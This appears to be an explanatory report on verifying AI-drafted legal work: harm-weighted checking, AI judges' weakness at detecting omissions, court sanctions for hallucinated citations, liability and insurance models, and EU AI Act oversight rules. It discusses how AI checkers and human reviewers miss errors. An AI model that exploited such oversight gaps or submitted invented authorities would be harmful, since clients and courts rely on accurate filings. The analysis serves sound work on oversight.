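The calculation so far gives equal weight to a wrong page number and a misdescribed case. Suppose four of the six errors are wrong page numbers and two are misdescribed cases, and the lawyer considers each misdescription ten times as harmful as a wrong page number.

Checker A finds 95% of the wrong pages and 60% of the misdescriptions. Checker B finds 50% of the wrong pages and 95% of the misdescriptions. A has the higher overall recall, 83% against 65%. But if a wrong page counts as one unit of harm and a misdescription as ten, A misses 8.2 units (4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.40 × 10) and B misses 3, so she should choose B.

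Nobody seems to know the right ratio. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) scored AI systems on legal citations, counting a wrong citation as 1, 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless review, but knew of no measured ratio for legal research. The lawyer may not need a precise ratio. B is the better choice whenever a misdescription does more than about 2.6 times the harm of a wrong page, and most lawyers would probably put the ratio well above that.

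She should also consider harm when deciding which claims to check herself. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and sample from the rest. If 30 of the 200 claims carry the main argument, she could check all 30 whether or not the AI flags them. Together with the other flagged claims, that takes about 43 checks and leaves 57 for a random sample.

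### The case that is missing from the draft

The calculation covers only the 200 claims in the draft, so it leaves out any controlling case that the draft never mentions. Even if the checker and the lawyer found all six errors and the calculation showed none left, she could still lose because of a missing case. Adding a seventh error to the total wouldn't fix this, because the 3% and the checker's recall both describe claims in the draft. Auditors have the same problem when they sample only recorded transactions.

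AI checkers are also much worse at detecting omissions than additions or changes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges transcripts of medical consultations and pairs of notes, one of which had a single error. When the error was an addition or a change, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A single omission may be especially hard to detect, since *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models did worse when a text had fewer omissions.

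Fox and colleagues got better results when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Their more sensitive version caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. A lawyer could similarly have an AI list the leading cases on her legal question without seeing the draft, then look for each in the brief. Her task is harder, though, because a transcript contains every fact the note could have left out, but no single document contains all the law that might apply.

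She should not ask an AI to pick the best authority from the cases already in the draft. When Demir removed the correct answer from a list of possible court holdings, general-purpose models picked a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time, even though "none of these" was an option. She should set aside time for her own search for contrary authority before she divides up the 100 checks.

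## Penalties, insurance and other ways to write the signing rule

The lawyer in the worked example chose her 100 checks carefully. Courts can't count on every signer to do that, so they punish some who plainly did not. It is harder to establish whether punishment makes other signers check, and rule-makers have other tools.

### Whether fines make lawyers check

Rodriguez collected 50 federal decisions from June 2023 to November 2025 in which judges considered Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers over AI hallucinations. The judges imposed them in 43. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, and in the 31 cases with a fine, the median total was $2,000. Some judges also made lawyers pay the other side's legal fees, and the largest fee award was $85,567.75.

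Rodriguez argues that these sanctions have not deterred lawyers. He cites the growing number of cases and a theory that punishment works when it is certain, severe and swift. Lawyers also have a financial reason to skip the checking. In a 2025 survey he cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work, and respondents said it made their work easier.

A rough calculation supports him on severity. Suppose checking a brief takes six hours and the lawyer values her time at $300 an hour, so the check costs her $1,800. If a $2,000 fine is her only concern, the check must lower her chance of being fined by at least 90 percentage points to be worthwhile. For a $110,000 penalty, a reduction of less than two points would be enough. Most lawyers also fear losing clients and their reputation, which gives them more reason to check.

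One award in Oregon has since reached that size. Two lawyers must pay $110,204.38 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which the judge called a "notorious outlier", according to the ABA Journal. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), compiled by a software vendor, reports that $15,500 of this was a penalty, at $500 per invented case and $1,000 per invented quotation. The rest was legal fees, which the judge set in March 2026. That month the Sixth Circuit fined two other lawyers $15,000 each, writing that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

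UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a Canadian lawyer had to pay his regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

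These awards are still unusual. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) put US sanctions for the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more, but the Oregon and Sixth Circuit cases made up $139,700 of that.

The number of cases has kept rising. By Vaquill's count, US decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 up to October 10. At that rate, the 2026 total would be a little over twice the 2025 total. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions worldwide in mid-May, including those about people without lawyers, and Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on the same list in October. The list therefore grew by about five decisions a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions.

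The increase shows that penalties have not stopped the problem, but it doesn't show whether they deter lawyers. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted papers lawyers submit, and as more lawyers use AI, the number of bad ones could rise even while their share falls. Many 2026 decisions also concern briefs that lawyers wrote before the largest awards.

A better test would sample briefs in Oregon before and after the *Couvrette* award and compare them with briefs from a state where no court had imposed a large penalty. If invented citations fell further in Oregon, the award probably made a difference.

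### Rodriguez's four proposals

Rodriguez proposes four changes to Rule 11 and the official guidance on it:

1. The committee that drafts the rule would explain what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. The signer would confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and would review AI-written arguments for logic, clarity and merit. She could not delegate this duty to another person or to software.
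2. Judges would apply the same objective standard whether a party or the judge started the sanctions proceedings.
3. The 21-day grace period would not apply to invented authorities. Withdrawing the paper could reduce the sanction but would not rule one out.
4. Judges could award legal fees even if nobody had filed a motion for sanctions.

The second proposal would resolve a disagreement among the federal appeals courts. When a judge raises the problem, most circuits ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen*, a lawyer filed three invented cases supplied by his client, Michael Cohen. The lawyer believed another lawyer had found them. The judge thought this was extreme carelessness at most, and so could not impose a sanction. A bad-faith standard gives a signer little reason to check the cases,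 because a lawyer who never opens them can honestly say she believed they were real.

The third proposal, removing the grace period, addresses a real weakness. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer who withdraws his fake citations after an opponent's warning, suffers no penalty and submits more fakes in his next brief. But the grace period doesn't apply when judges start proceedings themselves, as they did in all 50 of Rodriguez's cases. Removing it might encourage opponents to file more motions. It would also weaken a lawyer's incentive to correct a mistake quickly, unless judges reliably reduced sanctions for lawyers who did.

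Fee awards are probably the strongest deterrent of the four, because they have produced most of the large totals. They also pay the people who find the errors. In one New York case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his AI use (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Some judges already award fees in proceedings they started themselves, without waiting for an amendment.

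Only the first proposal tells a signer what to check. At least one state has already moved partway towards it by changing its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Rodriguez would also make the signer confirm that each case supports the argument. Neither rule would require the signer to look for cases that the draft left out.

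### When the signer only absorbs the blame

All of this assumes that the signer could have prevented the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish questioned that assumption in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can likewise protect the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent.

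One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators relied on this misleading display and got much of the blame. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had only minutes to work out the problem.

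A company could create a similar position by hiring one person to sign thousands of AI-drafted decisions a month. The company would have someone to blame for mistakes at the cost of one salary. Fining her would not improve later decisions, because she would still have only seconds to read each one.

Elish's argument applies less well to a lawyer who cites an invented case, since she could have looked it up in a minute or two. It applies better to a salaried reviewer with a quota, or to a signer who misses something that was never in the file.

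The main reply is that a rule can give the signer power along with the duty. North Carolina, for example, requires an engineer in responsible charge to have and use the authority to change or reject the design. That authority has little effect unless the work stops when she refuses to sign, she has the time and information to decide, and she can refuse without losing her job.

The power to reject a draft doesn't guarantee good judgment, as the Hyatt walkway collapse showed. But a regulator could at least check whether signers ever use that power. If a signer has approved 10,000 drafts and rejected none, either the drafts are excellent or she isn't really reviewing them. The regulator could plant a few errors to find out which.

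### A signer who decides how much to check

Three theoretical papers from 2026 examine how liability might affect checking. The most direct, by Huang and colleagues, models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result.

The signer weighs the effort of checking against what success or failure would mean for her. More checking finds more errors, but each additional hour finds fewer. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. Her employer has more at stake in the result than she does.

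The paper's illustrative values have the worker getting 75% of tasks right on her own and the AI 65%. She gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose that doing the task herself costs her 2.5 units of effort, and compare two workers who differ only in how well they check:

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI errors she would find with full effort | 17% | 67% |
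| Share she finds with the effort that suits her best | 0% | 58% |
| Tasks right without AI | 75% | 75% |
| Tasks right with AI | 65% | 80% |

Both workers give the task to the AI. The weak checker doesn't check the output, because she would find too few errors to justify the effort, so her results get worse. The strong checker finds more than half of the AI's errors, and her results improve. Huang and colleagues' main result is that the same tool can raise the quality of one worker's output and lower another's, even if both act sensibly.

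The changes can also be sudden. In the model, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, so a slight difference in checking ability can move her from one to the other.

Penalties have a similar threshold in this example. If the weak checker's loss from a failure rises from 6 units to 14, she still doesn't check, because checking isn't worth the effort. She starts only when the loss passes about 14.4. If real signers behave this way, a court that doubled a small fine and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that fines never work. Huang and colleagues also find that stronger incentives do not always leave the employer better off.

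Under the model, training could be an alternative to larger fines. If the weak checker learned to find errors as well as the strong one, she would check without any increase in the penalty. But the model covers one task at a time, and its thresholds are untested.

### A promise that courts may not enforce

Clients can also impose a penalty by contract. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) considers clients who cannot tell from an AI-drafted report whether the firm selling it still employs people who can catch the AI's mistakes. He assumes that a firm can prove it has such people only by promising to pay if the work fails, since a firm without them would expect to pay more often.

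The payment a firm promises for a failed job has to exceed the client's loss if the client can't always prove the failure. Suppose a failure would cost the client $100,000, but the client could prove it only half the time. The firm would have to promise $200,000 per proven failure for the client to recover the full loss on average. If the AI that checks for failures uses the same model as the AI that wrote the report, it may miss the same errors. That could lower the chance of proof to 40% and raise the necessary promise to $250,000.

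The firm must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise. American courts generally limit such clauses to something like the actual loss. English courts have been more flexible since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Cavendish v. Makdessi*. They refuse to enforce a clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that keeping skilled people behind an AI could count as such an interest, which produces a circle:

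1. Clients pay for human backup only if they can tell which firms have it.
2. They can tell only if firms can make large, enforceable promises.
3. Courts enforce large promises only if they see a market for human backup that needs protecting.

The "fixed point" in the title is a level of enforcement that sustains itself in this way. Enforcing only the actual loss is always a fixed point. If the law allows large enough promises, there is also a second stable outcome where courts enforce more. For England, Bauer puts the dividing line at 1.77 times the loss. The market moves towards large promises if people expect courts to enforce more than that, and back to plain compensation if they expect less.

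Bauer warns mainly about insurance, because a firm's promise to pay is worth only what the firm can pay. Insurers began excluding generative AI from some general liability policies in January 2026. In his model, if enough cover is lost for long enough, the market can fall below the threshold and not recover when the cover is restored.

The third step is the weakest. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, and he calibrated the model's values instead of measuring them. A proof checker verified part of the mathematics, but that can't show that judges would reason this way. Firms might also avoid the problem by drafting their contracts differently. The model concerns promises between businesses, so it does not limit what a judge can fine a lawyer.

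### An insurer that examines the checking

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, asks what happens if an insurer pays part of the promised sum. He compares two kinds of firm that use the same AI, one of which has kept people who catch more of the AI's failures. The insurer can audit training records, staffing and practice drills before it sets the premium.

If the insurer doesn't audit, it charges both firms the same. The insured part of the promise then costs the careless firm no more than the careful one, so a client learns nothing from it. If the insurer audits and charges the careless firm more, the insured part becomes informative too. At a fair premium, the amount of money that helps clients tell the firms apart is at most:

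firm's own capital + insurer's capital × chance that the audit reveals which kind of firm it is

Suppose the firm has $1 million and the insurer provides $10 million. Without an audit, only the firm's $1 million is informative. An audit that works half the time raises the informative amount to $6 million, and a perfect audit raises it to $11 million. As this amount grows, a single promise can distinguish the two firms over a wider range of contract sizes. Unaudited insurance can shift that range towards larger contracts but can't widen it.

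Insurance also weakens a firm's incentive to keep skilled staff, because the insurer pays for part of each failure. Audits restore some of that incentive by raising the premium for firms that let skilled staff go. As a side effect, clients who learn the audit results may no longer need the promise.

These results depend on simplified firms and invented figures, but the basic point needs few assumptions. A $10 million policy shows that somebody can pay, but it is little evidence of how carefully anyone checks. Staffing records are not much better evidence, since a scheduled reviewer can approve every draft without checking it. An insurer would learn more by planting errors in a firm's drafts and basing the premium on how many its reviewers caught.

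### Other ways to write the rule

Lawmakers and organisations have tried or proposed several alternatives to holding one signer responsible for each document. The alternatives differ in what they require people to check.

| Rule | What someone has to check | What can still go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a tested system | The system's error rate, before use and after updates | Individual results |
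| Make the firm answer | Whatever the firm thinks will prevent a penalty | Work the firm considers low-risk |
| Register each AI to a person or company | Whether an action is within the AI's authority | Whether the work is right |
| Require the power to override | Nothing specific, but a person must be able to step in | Results she doesn't look at |
| Cap submissions per person | Nothing, but each person has more time | Everything, if she uses the time for something else |
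| Require a recorded explanation | Whether she can explain the work | Details she doesn't mention |

Certifying a tested system suits a narrow task whose errors can be counted, such as the eye screening that already runs without a specialist's signature. Certifying a system that drafts legal briefs would be much harder, because experts disagree about what a good brief should contain.

**Holding the firm responsible** puts pressure on the people who choose the software and set the deadlines. A firm can also run planted-error tests, which a single signer could hardly organise alone. Joint responsibility under Rule 11 already applies some of this pressure. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California fined a lawyer $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had submitted fabricated citations. The judge also ordered him to circulate the decision to all the firm's lawyers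 and paralegals. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls the case apparently rare.

Judges have divided the blame between lawyers and their firms in different ways. Vaquill's tracker describes a 2025 California case in which two firms had to pay a total of $31,100 and no individual lawyer had to pay. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers but did not sanction their firm. Nobody has compared how carefully the lawyers at these firms checked their filings afterwards. If only the firm pays, a signer may worry less about her own mistakes, so holding both responsible seems safer.

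**Registration** is the main idea of *Law at the Speed of AI*. Its proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would record each AI system in an official registry and link it to at least one "identified legal person". A legal person can be a company, so the proposal doesn't guarantee that a human will be named. Software would compare each of the AI's actions with legal limits written in advance, and the responsible party could withdraw the AI's authority.

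A company might, for instance, bar its purchasing agent from spending more than $10,000 without approval. The software could block a $12,000 order immediately, which no human reviewer could do for thousands of agents. But it would not stop a $9,000 order for the wrong part. Registration would make it easier to identify who must answer for a mistake, and it could limit the damage, but someone would still have to check the work. The paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

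Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest legal answer to Elish. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most such uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

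Article 14 generally gives the overseer power but does not require her to check each result. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera footage to a database, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from the two-person check.

Bauer points out that a regulator can see whether a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can catch a mistake. He cites the knee-scan study, in which clinicians went along with an AI when it was wrong. Their full power to overrule it didn't help them notice its errors. Regulators could learn more by asking companies how well their overseers catch planted errors.

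**Caps** address the shortage of time. From October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that total submissions still rose, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October. Such a cap restrains only the most prolific submitters, so the total can rise if others submit more.

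STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027, according to its committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Even so, its public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the previous two conferences received.

A cap on signatures could work better, because it would apply directly to the person doing the checking. US federal rules already set a similar cap for laboratories. One person may examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and the laboratory must have at least 10% of the negative cases reviewed again. A regulator could set limits for AI-drafted documents after measuring how long a proper check takes. If a check takes half an hour, nobody could plausibly sign 100 documents in a day. A company could still get more documents signed by hiring more signers, which would also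 mean more people checking.

**A recorded explanation** tests whether the person understands the work. STOC, which allows authors to use AI, also requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

A lawyer could similarly record a few minutes on what her main cases decided and why they support her client. Someone who hadn't read the brief would find that difficult, though she could read out an AI-written explanation. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. At five minutes per draft, either method would take ten hours for 120 drafts a day, so a firm with that many would have to pick some at random. Even a clear explanation wouldn't reveal a wrong page number or a missing case.

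### Officers who sign for frontier AI

Lawmakers could also adapt the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates by requiring a senior officer at an AI company to sign its safety report. California nearly adopted a similar rule in SB 1047, which would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The state's later law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new frontier models, but it does not require a named officer to certify either document.

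An officer could honestly certify that her staff ran the tests described in the report on a new model, that the report includes the bad results, and that she knows of nothing false in it, but not that the model is safe in every use. Like the chief executives who sign company accounts, she would depend on what her staff told her, and some of them might depend on AI tools that checked the model. She would also need the authority to delay a release, or she could end up in the position that Elish describes.
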